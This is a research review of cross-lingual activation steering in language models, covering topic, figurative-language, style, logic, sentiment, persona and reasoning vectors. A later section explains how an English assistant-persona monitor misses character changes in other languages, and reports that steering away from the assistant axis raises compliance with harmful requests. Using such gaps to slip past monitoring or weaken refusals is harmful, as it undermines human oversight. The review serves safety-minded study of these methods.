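If a word had a natural opposite, as "good" has "bad", the team computed its topic vector by subtracting the activations on the opposite's sentences from those on the word's own sentences. For other words, they subtracted the activations on a general set of sentences. They also added a language vector for the desired output language, with a weight of 10, compared with 5 for the topic vector. They chose both weights using five held-out words.

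A sentence counted as a success if it contained the target word without stuttering or becoming incoherent. English topic vectors generally had the highest success rates, even compared with vectors from the language of the prompt and output. Schut and colleagues conclude that the space is not language-neutral and that the models select topic words in English. They cite a similar result by Wu and colleagues (2024), who found that English vectors worked as well as native ones or slightly better.

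The success measure limits what we can conclude from this, because it only checks for one word. A sentence that mentions a dog in passing counts as a success, just like one about dogs. Most of the target words are nouns and verbs, which the logit lens most often showed going through English, so a vector for a tone or an attitude might not show the same preference.

Steering success also depended on the choice of layers. The team tried every fifth layer for the topic vector and every second layer for the language vector, and reported results for the best ones. On average, steering worked at only 20% to 40% of layers, and English vectors were the least sensitive to the choice. English would have had an advantage for that reason alone if all languages had to share the same layers. The comparison was fairer if each language got its own best layers, but the success rates are still higher than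 a developer would get at a layer chosen in advance.

English vectors may also simply be less noisy. Suppose that the vector from each language is the sum of a shared concept direction of length 1 and an error of length σ, and that the errors are at right angles to the shared direction and to one another. The cosine similarity of two such vectors is

1 / (1 + σ²)

Schut and colleagues found a similarity of about 0.8 between topic vectors from different languages. Errors half as long as the shared part (σ = 0.5) could produce this similarity even if every language stored the concept in the same way. However, some of the difference is probably a systematic effect of language, because adding the matching language vectors made the topic vectors more similar.

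Errors are likely to be smaller in English because the models have seen more English text and their tokenizers split English words less. In Mixtral, the listed words average 1.31 tokens in English, 2.25 in German and 3.52 in Mandarin. Ten sentences per word are also too few to average out much noise.

Averaging the Dutch, French, German and Mandarin vectors for a topic could test this explanation. If their errors are independent, averaging halves the error, from 0.5 to 0.25 in the example. If the average worked as well as the English vector, there would be no need to assume that English has a special status. Schut and colleagues did not try this with topics, but a later experiment tried it with figures of speech.

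### Figures of speech in six languages

Figures of speech are a demanding test because many belong to one language. An English idiom translated word for word into Chinese is usually no longer an idiom. In *Cross-Lingual Steering for Figurative Language Generation* (May 2026), Liu, Zhan and colleagues tested vectors for idiom, metaphor, irony and sarcasm in English, Chinese, Bengali, Spanish, Italian and German. The models were Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Ministral-3-8B-Instruct.

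For each language and figure, the researchers averaged the last-token activations over up to 500 human-labelled examples, then subtracted the average over an equal number of literal image captions in the same language. They scaled the difference to the typical length of an activation at the chosen layer and added it to every token of the prompt.

Each prompt contained a literal caption for the model to continue and no instructions about style. Without steering, Qwen3-8B continued a caption about a house with a view of the kitchen by describing natural light and sleek countertops. With a metaphor vector from German, it wrote in English that the kitchen becomes "the heart of the home". An idiom vector from Spanish led Llama to write that a young baseball player "grinned from ear to ear".

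The main measure is the target behaviour rate:

TBR = outputs with the intended figure of speech / all outputs

DeepSeek-v4-flash, another language model, judged whether the figure was present. A human annotator checked 800 English and Chinese outputs without seeing the judge's labels and agreed with the judge on 93.5% of them. The judge missed 17.5% of the figures that the annotator found and had few false positives, so the rates are probably a little too low.

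Idiom, metaphor and irony each have 6 × 5 = 30 ordered language pairs. Sarcasm has only 4 × 3 = 12, because the researchers had no suitable Spanish or German data. There are therefore 102 comparisons per model and 408 in total, each normally with 500 prompts. The table shows the average TBR in percent and how many comparisons showed a statistically significant change.

| Figure | Comparisons | No steering | Vector from another language | Significantly higher | Significantly lower |
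|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaphor | 120 | 32.2 | 49.4 | 93 | 4 |
| Idiom | 120 | 5.8 | 11.4 | 72 | 0 |
| Irony | 120 | 2.6 | 7.7 | 58 | 0 |
| Sarcasm | 48 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 10 | 2 |
| All | 408 | 12.1 | 20.4 | 233 | 6 |

Metaphor accounts for about 60% of the overall gain of 8.3 points. Sarcasm hardly changed, but native vectors had little effect on it either. The gain also varied by model, from 3.5 points on Llama to 12.0 on Qwen3-32B.

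A comparison with random vectors rules out simple disturbance of the activations as the main cause of the higher TBR. In German, for example, Qwen3-8B had a TBR of 7.8% without steering, 7.6% with random vectors, 20.2% with native vectors and 27.2% with vectors from other languages.

Steering made the text less coherent. The share of Qwen3-8B outputs that were clearly incoherent rose from 1.5% to 20.9%, and counting only reasonably coherent outputs reduces the model's gain from 11.4 to 9.4 points. Asking for the figure directly worked much better than steering. When asked, Qwen3-8B produced it in 51.2% of outputs and Ministral in 87.4%, compared with 20.0% and 26.4% when steered with vectors from other languages. The experiment is therefore more useful as evidence about shared representations than as support for using steering as a writing tool.

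### Why an average of other languages can beat the native vector

Liu and colleagues also split each native vector into a shared part and a remainder. For a German metaphor vector, they averaged the metaphor vectors of the other five languages and removed the German vector's component along that average.

If the average is (1, 0) and the German vector is (0.8, 0.6), the shared part is (0.8, 0) and the remainder is (0, 0.6). The researchers scaled the remainder to length 1, which gives (0, 1) here. They then used the average and the scaled remainder as steering vectors at the same strength. The table gives the TBR in percent, averaged over the four models.

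| Target | No steering | Native vector | Other languages, one at a time | Average of other languages | Native remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 15 | 23 | 24 | 27 | 14 |
| Chinese | 15 | 24 | 21 | 23 | 20 |
| Bengali | 3 | 9 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| Spanish | 10 | 16 | 20 | 23 | 8 |
| Italian | 12 | 25 | 20 | 22 | 20 |
| German | 13 | 24 | 27 | 30 | 16 |

For English, Spanish and German, the average of the other languages' vectors worked better than the native vector on all four models. This makes sense if each vector is a shared direction plus errors and language-specific differences. If these deviations are half as long as the shared direction (σ = 0.5), a single vector has a cosine similarity of 0.89 with that direction, while an average of five has 0.98. A native vector may contain useful information about its language, but it also keeps all the noise from its own dataset.

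The remainder did worse than the full native vector in all 24 combinations of model and language, so the shared direction matters. In English and Spanish, the remainder did no better than no steering, but it still worked in Chinese and Italian. On Qwen3-8B, it raised the rate of Italian metaphors by 48.0 points, compared with 55.8 for the full vector, so most of that effect did not need the shared direction.

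Scaling the remainder to full length complicates the comparison. If a native vector is almost parallel to the average, the remainder is small and may be mostly noise, which the scaling magnifies. Adding each part at its original length would show more directly how much it contributes.

These results weaken the case for English as a special source. The average that worked so well on English prompts did not include English, and English was the weakest source of the six languages. Over the three figures available in every language, English vectors raised the TBR in other languages by an average of 6.4 points, while Bengali vectors raised it by 13.7.

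These averages slightly overstate how well Bengali works as a source, because they leave out each language as its own target and Bengali was the hardest target. If each gain is roughly the sum of a source effect and a target effect, the corrected averages are about 6.9 points for English, still the lowest, and 12.4 for Bengali.

These results don't establish that Bengali is the best language for making vectors, because Liu and colleagues used a different dataset for almost every combination of language and figure of speech, and some datasets may contain clearer examples than others. Schut and colleagues' sentences were more comparable because one model wrote them all from the same instructions. The two experiments also tested different kinds of concepts, and models may choose nouns in a space close to English but represent metaphor in a way that favours no language. Repeating the topic experiment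 with averaged vectors would show whether the disagreement comes from the concepts or from noise.

A language can be a good source of vectors but a poor target for them. Vectors from other languages barely changed Bengali's TBR on Qwen3-8B, but raised it by 4.4 to 8.7 points on Ministral. When asked directly for a figure of speech in Bengali, Qwen3-8B produced one only 20.8% of the time, compared with 61.1% for Ministral. The weak transfer may therefore be partly due to Qwen3-8B's limited ability to write figuratively in Bengali. The judge was also less accurate in Bengali than in the other languages.

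### Metaphor or merely a different kind of text

The figurative examples differ from image captions in more than their figures of speech; some of the ironic ones, for instance, are tweets. Liu and colleagues caution that their vectors can reflect genre, register, wording and meaning.

One of their controls shows that this concern is serious. For English and Chinese targets, they steered with averaged vectors for the wrong figures of speech, taken from other languages. A prompt meant to produce metaphors, for example, received a mixture of idiom, irony and sarcasm vectors. The TBR was 16.1% without steering, 22.8% with the wrong figures and 25.3% with the right one, so the wrong figures produced 6.7 points of the 9.2-point gain. The right figure beat the wrong ones by about 5 points on the two Qwen models and by practically nothing on Llama and Ministral.

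Much of the common direction may thus be a general shift away from plain description. That shift could still be a real feature of figurative language, since idioms and metaphors have a lot in common, or it could be the difference between captions and livelier text.

Two further controls help separate these possibilities. In the first, the researchers replaced the captions with examples from the figurative datasets that lacked the intended figure of speech, which made the two sides more alike in genre. With these vectors, Qwen3-8B's TBR across languages still rose from 11.7% to 24.9%.

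The second control also matched the meaning. DeepSeek-v4-flash wrote 50 pairs of metaphorical and literal sentences in each of two languages, such as "His words were daggers to her heart" and "His words deeply hurt her emotionally". Steered with vectors from these pairs, Qwen3-8B wrote metaphors at the following rates on 100 prompts per target.

| Extraction language | Target | No steering | Captions as contrast | Matched pairs |
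|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 30% | 66% | 76% |
| English | Chinese | 49% | 77% | 83% |
| Chinese | English | 30% | 84% | 83% |
| Chinese | Chinese | 49% | 90% | 86% |

This is good evidence that a metaphor vector can transfer without relying on topic or genre, at least between English and Chinese in one model. The same model wrote the pairs and judged the outputs, so the judgements could be biased towards what that model classes as metaphor. Irony and sarcasm, which showed much smaller gains, had no equally careful control.

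### Styles from English applied to Finnish

Finnish is unrelated to English and has very different grammar, which makes the pair a useful test. Leino and Karlgren (2025) studied it in *Controlling Language and Style of Multi-lingual Generative Language Models with Control Vectors*. They used a chat version of Poro-34B, a model trained on both languages, and 100 questions from TruthfulQA, a set designed to elicit common misconceptions.

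The researchers first made a language vector from 997 translated sentence pairs and added it at every layer, rescaling the state to its original length each time. Another model, Mistral Large 2, rated the fluency of the Finnish and the correctness of the answers from 1 to 4.

| Question and method | Finnish fluency | Correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Finnish question, no steering | 3.89 | 2.79 |
| English question, language vector | 3.67 | 2.47 |
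| English question, Finnish instruction | 3.06 | 2.66 |

The vector produced better Finnish than the instruction did, but its answers were less correct. Leino and Karlgren suggest that the vector captures something besides language. In one experiment, for example, they calculated it from a single pair of sentences about printers and asked in English why veins appear blue. The model answered in fairly fluent Finnish, but about the colour of ink in inkjet printers. With one pair, the topic does not cancel completely, even though the two sentences are translations of each other. Using more pairs kept the answers closer to the question.

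For style, Leino and Karlgren started from 157 informal excerpts from English podcasts. Mistral Large 2 rewrote each one twice, once in a formal style and once in an exaggeratedly cheerful, "jolly" style. The researchers applied the resulting vectors, which came only from English text, to both English and Finnish questions. The judge compared each steered answer with an unsteered one and chose the answer closer to the intended style. If its choice changed when the two answers swapped places, the comparison counted as a tie.

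| Style | English: steered answer wins | English: tie | Finnish: steered answer wins | Finnish: tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jolly | 98% | 1% | 96% | 3% |
| Conversational | 92% | 7% | 83% | 12% |

The jolly style transferred almost completely, perhaps because the sample answers are full of emojis, which are the same in both languages. The conversational style, which is closer to an ordinary test of formality, lost nine points in Finnish. Leino and Karlgren selected the podcast excerpts by words such as "gonna", "yeah" and "dude", so that vector may partly represent English slang with no direct Finnish counterpart.

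A win means only that the steered answer had more of the style than the unsteered one. It does not measure how strong the style was or how good the Finnish was, and one conversational answer won despite broken grammar. Leino and Karlgren did not make a style vector from Finnish text, so it is unknown whether one would have done better.

### Logical validity

Language models, like people, tend to accept an argument when its conclusion sounds true. "All flowers are plants; no blossoms are plants; therefore some blossoms are not flowers" is valid by the usual rules of the syllogism, but the false premise makes it easy to reject. In *Can Activation Steering Generalize Across Languages?*, Maraia, Ranaldi and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce this bias in six models with interventions learned from English. They tested the interventions on English arguments and on GPT-4 translations of them into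 nine other languages.

Their simplest method has three steps:

1. Average the activations on valid English arguments that the model judged correctly, and do the same for invalid ones. This gives two centres, C(valid) and C(invalid).
2. Train a probe on English activations to predict whether an argument is valid.
3. For a new argument in any language, let the probe choose a centre C and move the state h towards it.

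h ← h + α(C − h)

The table shows accuracy in percent for four of the models. The last two columns average the results for German, Spanish, French, Italian, Russian and Chinese.

| Model | English: no steering | English: steered | Six languages: no steering | Six languages: steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 78.1 | 97.3 | 64.9 | 88.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 72.7 | 89.6 | 68.6 | 88.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 64.0 | 92.5 | 60.5 | 79.1 |
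| Llama-3.1-8B | 58.9 | 87.4 | 57.5 | 84.5 |

The large gains may have little to do with better reasoning. Maraia and colleagues set α to 1, which reduces the rule to h ← C. This replaces the state with the average English state for "valid" or "invalid", so nothing specific to the argument remains. The model may then do little more than output the probe's classification.

The results fit this reading. In the nine other languages, the four models answered correctly at least 97% of the time on average when the probe was right. Their overall accuracy never exceeded the probe's, which ranged from 81% to 92%. Maraia and colleagues acknowledge that the probe limits how well the method can perform. Using the probe's prediction directly as the answer would show whether steering adds anything.

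The probe learned a boundary between valid and invalid arguments from English activations that also separates most arguments in other languages, and steering with an English centre makes the model give the right answer in those languages. This is evidence for a shared representation of validity. It doesn't show that one fixed vector can make a model more logical in any language, because the method needs a correct verdict before it can set the steering direction.

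More complicated interventions transferred less reliably. The team trained small networks to turn the state for a concrete argument into the state for its abstract form, such as "all X are Y". One version raised Mistral's accuracy in English from 64.0% to 84.1% but lowered accuracy across the nine other languages from 60.1% to 55.7%. A linear version transferred better when the probe was right, which suggests the network had learned details specific to English.

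### Emotion, truthfulness and toxicity

There is also some evidence that emotion vectors work outside English. *Emotions Where Art Thou* (2025) trained an intervention that changes which emotion a model perceives in a text. For most emotions, accuracy after steering was typically above 85% across three models. Results were particularly strong in French, German and Italian, and many emotions were also easy to steer in Hindi. These scores measure only perception, so they do not show that the intervention can make a model write angry or joyful answers.

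*Cross-lingual Functional Vectors for Emotion Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a related result, also on classification, for function vectors, which make a model perform a task without solved examples in the prompt. Vectors for recognising emotions worked across languages and partly replaced the examples. *AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures* (2025) found that vectors from English could shift the emotional tone of Gemma 2 9B's written answers to English questions, but this result does not show that the vectors transfer to other languages. *Steering with Multilingual Lexicons for Sentiment Control in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) tests the simpler contrast between positive and negative sentiment in text generated in 11 languages.

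The evidence on truthfulness is less direct because Manev did not apply the vector outside English. Manev concludes that both steering vectors and DPO fine-tuning can change results on a particular benchmark without giving a broad improvement that transfers. For toxicity, Liu and colleagues cite Li, Yong and Bach (2024), who found that preference tuning generalised across languages. Preference tuning changes the model's weights, so this result does not establish that a toxicity vector would transfer as well.

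## Where concept vectors transfer poorly or differ by language

Most successful transfers so far have been between languages with plenty of training text. In other languages, steered answers often fail to show the intended trait. The vector may be noisy, the concept may lie along a different direction, the model may write the language badly, or the classifier may score the output incorrectly. These problems need different remedies, and a low success rate alone is not enough to tell them apart.

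### How to tell the causes apart

A concept vector can be noisy if the model is weak in the extraction language, or if the example texts are few or badly translated. To measure the noise, a researcher can extract the vector twice from separate sets of texts and calculate the cosine similarity between the two. If the similarity is low, much of each vector is error, and the vector should steer weakly in every language, including the extraction language.

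If the concept lies along a different direction in the target language, the vectors from both languages can be reliable and still disagree. Suppose again that every vector is a true direction plus independent errors. Two languages that share the true direction should then have a cosine similarity of about

√(r₁ · r₂)

where r₁ and r₂ are the similarities between repeated extractions in each language. With values of 0.9 and 0.8, the expected similarity is 0.85, so a measured similarity of 0.5 would be too low for noise to explain. The decisive test is to steer with both vectors at the same strength. If the directions really differ in a way that matters, the native vector should work better than the English one.

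If a model can barely write Hausa, no steering vector can make it write cheerful Hausa. The native vector fails too, as does a plain request for cheerful text. Poor ability in the target language may have contributed to the weak figurative steering in Bengali that Liu and colleagues found on Qwen3-8B, and to the weak language forcing in Tibetan and Maltese in *CLaS-Bench*. Repeating these experiments with models that write the languages better would test this explanation.

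Steering may also have an effect that the classifier misses. If a classifier detects only half of all cheerful texts, a real rise from 10% to 50% looks like a rise from 5% to 25%. Native speakers can check for this by labelling a sample of steered and unsteered texts without knowing which is which.

### Sentiment control with word lists

*Steering with Multilingual Lexicons for Sentiment Control in Low-Resource Languages* covers four high-resource languages (English, German, Chinese and Japanese), four mid-resource languages (Indonesian, Icelandic, Estonian and Basque) and three low-resource languages (Hausa, Javanese and Sundanese). It uses the base versions of Gemma 3 4B, Qwen3 4B and Llama 3.2 3B.

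Many languages have few sentences labelled for sentiment, so the paper made its vectors from a word list. The list contains English words that people rated from 0 (unpleasant) to 1 (pleasant), along with automatic translations. The method has four steps:

1. Take words rated above 0.8 as positive and words rated below 0.2 as negative. Run each word through the model on its own and average the activations over its tokens.
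2. At each layer, take the difference in means between the positive and negative words. The English vector uses only English words, while the pooled vector uses words from all 11 languages.
3. Find the layers where a probe best separates the two groups. Within each layer, keep only the entries of the residual stream that a second classifier relies on, because changing all entries often produced gibberish.
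4. At each step of generation, add the vector to the last token's state for positive sentiment, or subtract it for negative sentiment.

For each language, each model continued 1,000 neutral sentences, such as "He turned on the computer", once with positive and once with negative steering. A continuation counted as a success if GPT-4.1 detected the intended sentiment and a language classifier detected the right language. The table gives average success rates in percent.

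| Model | High-resource: English vector | High-resource: pooled | Mid-resource: English vector | Mid-resource: pooled | Low-resource: English vector | Low-resource: pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 88.2 | 87.0 | 69.3 | 71.8 | 39.3 | 41.3 |
| Qwen3 4B | 41.8 | 40.7 | 20.9 | 23.4 | 5.6 | 5.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 43.8 | 42.8 | 25.1 | 26.5 | 7.2 | 6.6 |

The pooled vector did significantly better than the English one in mid-resource languages on all three models. In low-resource languages, it did so only on Gemma, where success rose from 54.6% to 58.9% in Hausa but hardly changed in Javanese (37.8% and 37.9%). The paper's general claim that pooled word lists work better for low-resource languages therefore has support from only one model. On every model, the choice of vector mattered far less than the target language.

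### Whether poor writing limits control

The paper argues that a model's limited proficiency in a language restricts control even when the steering direction is right. The pooled vector's separate percentage scores for sentiment and language give some support for this.

| Model and language | Right sentiment | Right language | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, English | 94.4 | 99.7 | 94.3 |
| Gemma, Hausa | 64.4 | 90.1 | 58.9 |
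| Gemma, Javanese | 62.7 | 64.5 | 37.9 |
| Gemma, Sundanese | 63.7 | 46.1 | 27.2 |
| Qwen, Hausa | 4.9 | 60.9 | 2.1 |
| Qwen, Javanese | 28.6 | 52.3 | 9.8 |

Gemma produced the intended sentiment about equally often in the three low-resource languages, but its success rate in Sundanese was less than half its rate in Hausa because it so often wrote in another language. Comparing how often it did this with and without steering would show whether the vector causes the switch or the model switches on its own. Qwen failed differently in Hausa, rarely producing even the intended sentiment.

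Concept vectors look similar across languages. The cosine similarity between the English and Javanese sentiment vectors was 0.98 in Gemma, 0.97 in Llama and 0.91 in Qwen. Yet steering succeeded in less than 5% of Llama's Javanese continuations, a lower rate than Qwen's, so similarity to the English vector doesn't guarantee control.

A smaller test in Javanese had a similar result. With the selected entries steered, 27 of Qwen's 100 continuations had the intended sentiment, compared with 12 when random entries in the same layers were steered. Counting only continuations written in Javanese, the figures were 9 and 6, which is not a significant difference. The vector evidently affected sentiment, but most of the affected text was not in Javanese.

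These results make the claim plausible but don't establish it. The paper calculated a Javanese vector to compare directions but never steered with it. If that vector had failed as well, the case for limited proficiency would be much stronger. The similarities were also calculated over all entries of the residual stream, while steering changed only selected ones, so two vectors can be nearly parallel overall and still differ considerably in the entries used for steering. In the middle layers the paper examined, the English and pooled vectors shared at most about a third of their selected entries.

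The judge, GPT-4.1, is another source of uncertainty. Human annotators agreed with its labels on 145 of 150 English texts, but a native speaker agreed on only 117 of 150 Javanese texts. Of the 50 Javanese texts it labelled neutral, 15 were positive or negative, so it missed some successes. It also labelled seven negative texts as positive. These errors affect the exact rates, but not the finding that Gemma wrote only 64.5% of its Javanese continuations in the right language, which a different classifier measured.

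Steering can sometimes improve a model's poor writing. In *Want Better Synthetic Data?*, adding the quality vector for Amharic at an early layer of Llama 3.1 8B raised the F1 score of classifiers trained on the model's texts by 13.1 points, though part of the gain may come from greater variety in the texts.

### Vectors that are too long

English vectors may also fail because they are too long. In Gemma, the pooled sentiment vector had a length of about 5,000, compared with about 2,000 for the vector from Javanese words. The model's activations for positive and negative Javanese words are therefore closer together, and adding a vector scaled for English can move the activations well outside their usual range. At high strengths, the steered text collapsed into fragments and repetition, more often with the English vector than with the pooled one.

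To separate the effect of length from that of direction, the paper shortened the English vector to the length of the pooled one and tested both on Gemma in Hausa. The English vector succeeded in 54.6% of continuations in its original setting and 56.5% when it used the same layers, entries and strength as the pooled vector, which succeeded in 58.9%. Length and placement account for almost half of the pooled vector's lead. The remaining difference was significant for sentiment by itself but not for the full success rate.

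The English vector might have done even better with weaker steering. Its best strength was 0.5, the lowest value in the search, and the paper used one strength per model for all languages. Length could also explain an odd result in Qwen, where the pooled vector did worse than the English one on Chinese prompts (48.0% against 53.4%). The paper suggests that Qwen represents Chinese in a specialised way that other languages dilute, but this can't by itself explain why the English vector, which contains no Chinese words, worked better.

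### The assistant persona in 31 languages

Sentiment vectors from different languages were nearly parallel, but those for a chatbot's character are not. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, measured the difference between a model answering as its usual helpful self and the same model playing a role. They worked mainly with Qwen3-32B and followed a method that Lu and colleagues (2026) had developed in English:

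1. Ask the model 50 questions without assigning a role, and average its activations over the answers. This is the default state.
2. Tell the model to play each of 30 roles, such as a doctor, a soldier or an alien, and ask the same questions. Another model picks the answers that fully stay in the role, and their activations give an average for each role.
3. Subtract the mean of the role averages from the default state. The result is the assistant axis, a concept vector that points from role-playing towards the default assistant.

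Yoo and colleagues did this separately in English and 30 other languages, using machine translations of the questions and roles. They compared each language's axis with the English one at layer 32. They classified languages by their share of Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages.

| Languages | Cosine similarity to the English axis |
|---|---|
| High-resource, average | 0.846 |
| Medium-resource, average | 0.777 |
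| Low-resource, average | 0.577 |
| Spanish (highest) | 0.911 |
| Chinese | 0.621 |
| Swahili (lowest) | 0.378 |

Random noise explains little of the difference between the English and Swahili axes, which have a measured similarity of 0.378. When the researchers repeated the extraction, the two English axes had a similarity of 0.969 and the two Swahili axes 0.886. If both languages shared one true direction, the similarity between English and Swahili would be about √(0.969 · 0.886), or 0.93, according to the formula above.

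However, repeating the extraction would not reveal errors common to both runs, such as a bad translation of a role. Weak role-playing may also distort the axes. The model fully played its role in 82% of answers in high-resource languages but 38% in low-resource ones. Yoo and colleagues repeated the analysis with all answers, including those that broke character, and found the same relation to web share. This rules out unequal numbers of usable answers as the cause, but not weak role-playing itself.

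Another extraction method gave higher similarities to English, averaging 0.918 for high-resource languages and 0.713 for low-resource languages. The ranking by resource level therefore seems more reliable than the size of the gap. The same ranking appeared in Gemma 2 27B and, less strongly, in Llama 3.3 70B.

Chinese is an exception to this pattern. It has one of the largest shares of web pages in the set, but its axis had an average similarity of only 0.509 to the axes of the other non-English languages, which averaged 0.785 among themselves. The Chinese axis was also the longest of all 31, so the model clearly separates its default state from role-playing in Chinese, but along a different direction. Yoo and colleagues suggest that the Chinese persona may include some rule-following, since Qwen models refuse some political questions in Chinese, but they did not test this explanation.

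The axes still have much in common. Yoo and colleagues used a refined version of the logit lens to find the words most closely associated with each axis. In 26 languages, the top word was "recommendations" or "policies". Chinese was the only language whose top word was not a noun for something an assistant might offer or prescribe.

In nine languages, steering the model towards the assistant made it less likely to help with harmful requests, and steering it away had the opposite effect. A language's own axis had a slightly stronger effect than the English axis, mainly when steering away from the assistant. The English axis therefore contains much of what controls this behaviour in other languages, even where the two axes point in considerably different directions.

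### Using an English persona vector in other languages

A developer can monitor a model's character by measuring how far its state lies along the English axis and raising an alarm when the value falls too low. This can miss changes in other languages. The Swahili and English axes have a similarity of 0.378, so a move of 10 units along the Swahili axis registers as only 3.8 units on the English one.

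The monitor can also raise false alarms. Lu and colleagues proposed activation capping, which raises the state to a minimum value along the axis whenever it falls below that value. Yoo and colleagues checked a minimum that Lu and colleagues had set from English answers. The default state was above it in English but below it in all 30 other languages, so the cap would alter ordinary answers in those languages. The shortfall was generally larger in languages with less web text.

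Yoo and colleagues interpret this as a default persona that lies closer to role-playing in low-resource languages. But some of the shortfall may be unrelated to persona. Swahili and English text produce states that differ by a language vector. If that vector has a component along the English assistant axis, it shifts all Swahili answers by the same amount along that axis, whether or not the model is playing a role. Comparing how far the default and role-playing states shift from English to Swahili would separate the two explanations.

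In either case, reusing a threshold from English is unsafe. A developer should at least measure the normal range of values in each language and set the threshold from that. It also helps to extract a native axis, compare it with the English one, and test the monitor on known changes of character in that language. The English vector is a reasonable starting point for adjusting a model's character, but its strength needs to be calibrated separately for each language. Yoo and colleagues scaled their steering to the typical length of the activations in each language.

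The extraction language also matters for refusal. In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, Ivanova (2026) found that refusal directions extracted from languages with effective safety training transfer widely, while those from two languages where that training had little effect do not.

### Improving reasoning with features from English

Transfer from a high-resource language can also help, particularly if the model has an ability that it uses less reliably in another language. In *Enhancing Low-Resource Language Reasoning via High-Resource Language Feature Transfer*, Song, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested this on instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 7B. They took features from answers in English or Spanish and used them to steer reasoning in Thai, Korean, Swahili and Vietnamese. They call all four low-resource, although Korean and Vietnamese have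 far more text than Swahili.

For English and Korean, the method works as follows:

1. Collect the problems that the model solves in English but not in Korean.
2. At each token of these answers, record the most active SAE feature at layer 20. Keep the features that appear in the correct English answers but never in the wrong Korean ones.
3. Rank these features by the number of English answers in which they appear. Discard the most common half, which may reflect general habits of writing, and the rarest tenth.
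4. For each remaining feature, subtract its average activation in correct Korean answers from its average in correct English ones. Multiply the feature's direction by this difference, add up the results and add the sum, times α, to every token that the model generates in Korean.

Steering raised accuracy in all 40 combinations of model, test, reference language and target language. The table shows the percent accuracy without and with steering when English is the reference language. MATH500 contains harder problems than MGSM, and the psychology questions are multiple-choice.

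| Test and model | English | Thai | Korean | Swahili | Vietnamese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500, Gemma | 56.9 | 48.2 → 49.2 | 49.2 → 52.4 | not tested | 48.2 → 51.8 |
| MATH500, Qwen | 73.6 | 60.8 → 63.7 | 65.0 → 66.6 | not tested | 63.7 → 66.6 |
| MGSM, Gemma | 89.6 | 78.4 → 82.4 | 76.4 → 78.4 | 75.6 → 79.2 | not tested |
| MGSM, Qwen | 95.2 | 80.4 → 82.0 | 79.6 → 80.0 | 15.2 → 19.6 | not tested |
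| Psychology, Gemma | 57.3 | 32.7 → 33.3 | 17.7 → 23.3 | 8.3 → 10.3 | 40.7 → 42.4 |
| Psychology, Qwen | 59.9 | 39.4 → 41.6 | 42.5 → 44.1 | 15.3 → 17.4 | 49.5 → 53.1 |

Song and colleagues report that steering closes 25% to 33% of the gap to the reference language. That range holds only for Gemma's averages on the two mathematical tests, while individual results run from 1% to 69%. The measure is

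recovery = (steered − unsteered) / (reference − unsteered)

and it depends heavily on the reference. On MATH500, Qwen gained 2.9 points in Vietnamese with features from either language. This counts as a recovery of 29% against English but 69% against Spanish, because Qwen's accuracy in Spanish was lower to begin with. Some gains are also tiny. The improvement for Korean on MGSM with Qwen is a single question out of 250.

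In control experiments on MATH500, the choice of features appeared to matter, though not equally for every language. Gemma's average accuracy across Thai, Korean and Vietnamese was 48.6% without steering, 49.0% with random features and 51.1% with the selected ones. Reversing the vector lowered accuracy to 46.9%. In Vietnamese, however, random features did slightly better than the selected ones (52.3% against 51.8%).

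Suppressing the selected features also made Gemma less accurate in English. Its accuracy fell from 56.9% to 50.2% when Song and colleagues suppressed the features chosen for Korean, and to 55.1% when they suppressed random features. Suppressing the features chosen for Thai had a much weaker effect.

The features seem to represent more than English words. Of 28 features selected for Korean, 25 were also active on Korean text, including some that respond to quantities and equality. One of them reached a peak activation of 63.6 in English but only 28.0 in Korean, which fits the idea that the model has the feature but uses it less strongly in Korean. The steered answers mostly stayed in the target language, so the gains did not come from switching to English. The largest change was in Gemma's MATH500 answers in Vietnamese, where the share of Vietnamese text fell from 99.0% to 89.7% under steering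 with features from Spanish.

A more serious concern is that Song and colleagues describe no separate set of problems for selecting features. If they selected and tested features on the same problems, some of the gain may be specific to those problems. Features selected for Korean also raised Gemma's accuracy on MGSM in Bengali, from 75.6% to 78.8%, but this doesn't rule out the concern because MGSM contains the same problems in every language. Selecting features on half the problems and testing on the other half would show how much of the gain remains.

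These tests also avoid two of the obstacles in the sentiment experiment. A program can check a number or an answer letter without judging tone in Javanese, and a correct answer doesn't require elegant writing. The model still has to understand the question and reason in the language, which seems to limit the gain. Even with steering, Qwen solved fewer than 20% of the Swahili problems on MGSM, compared with 95.2% in English.
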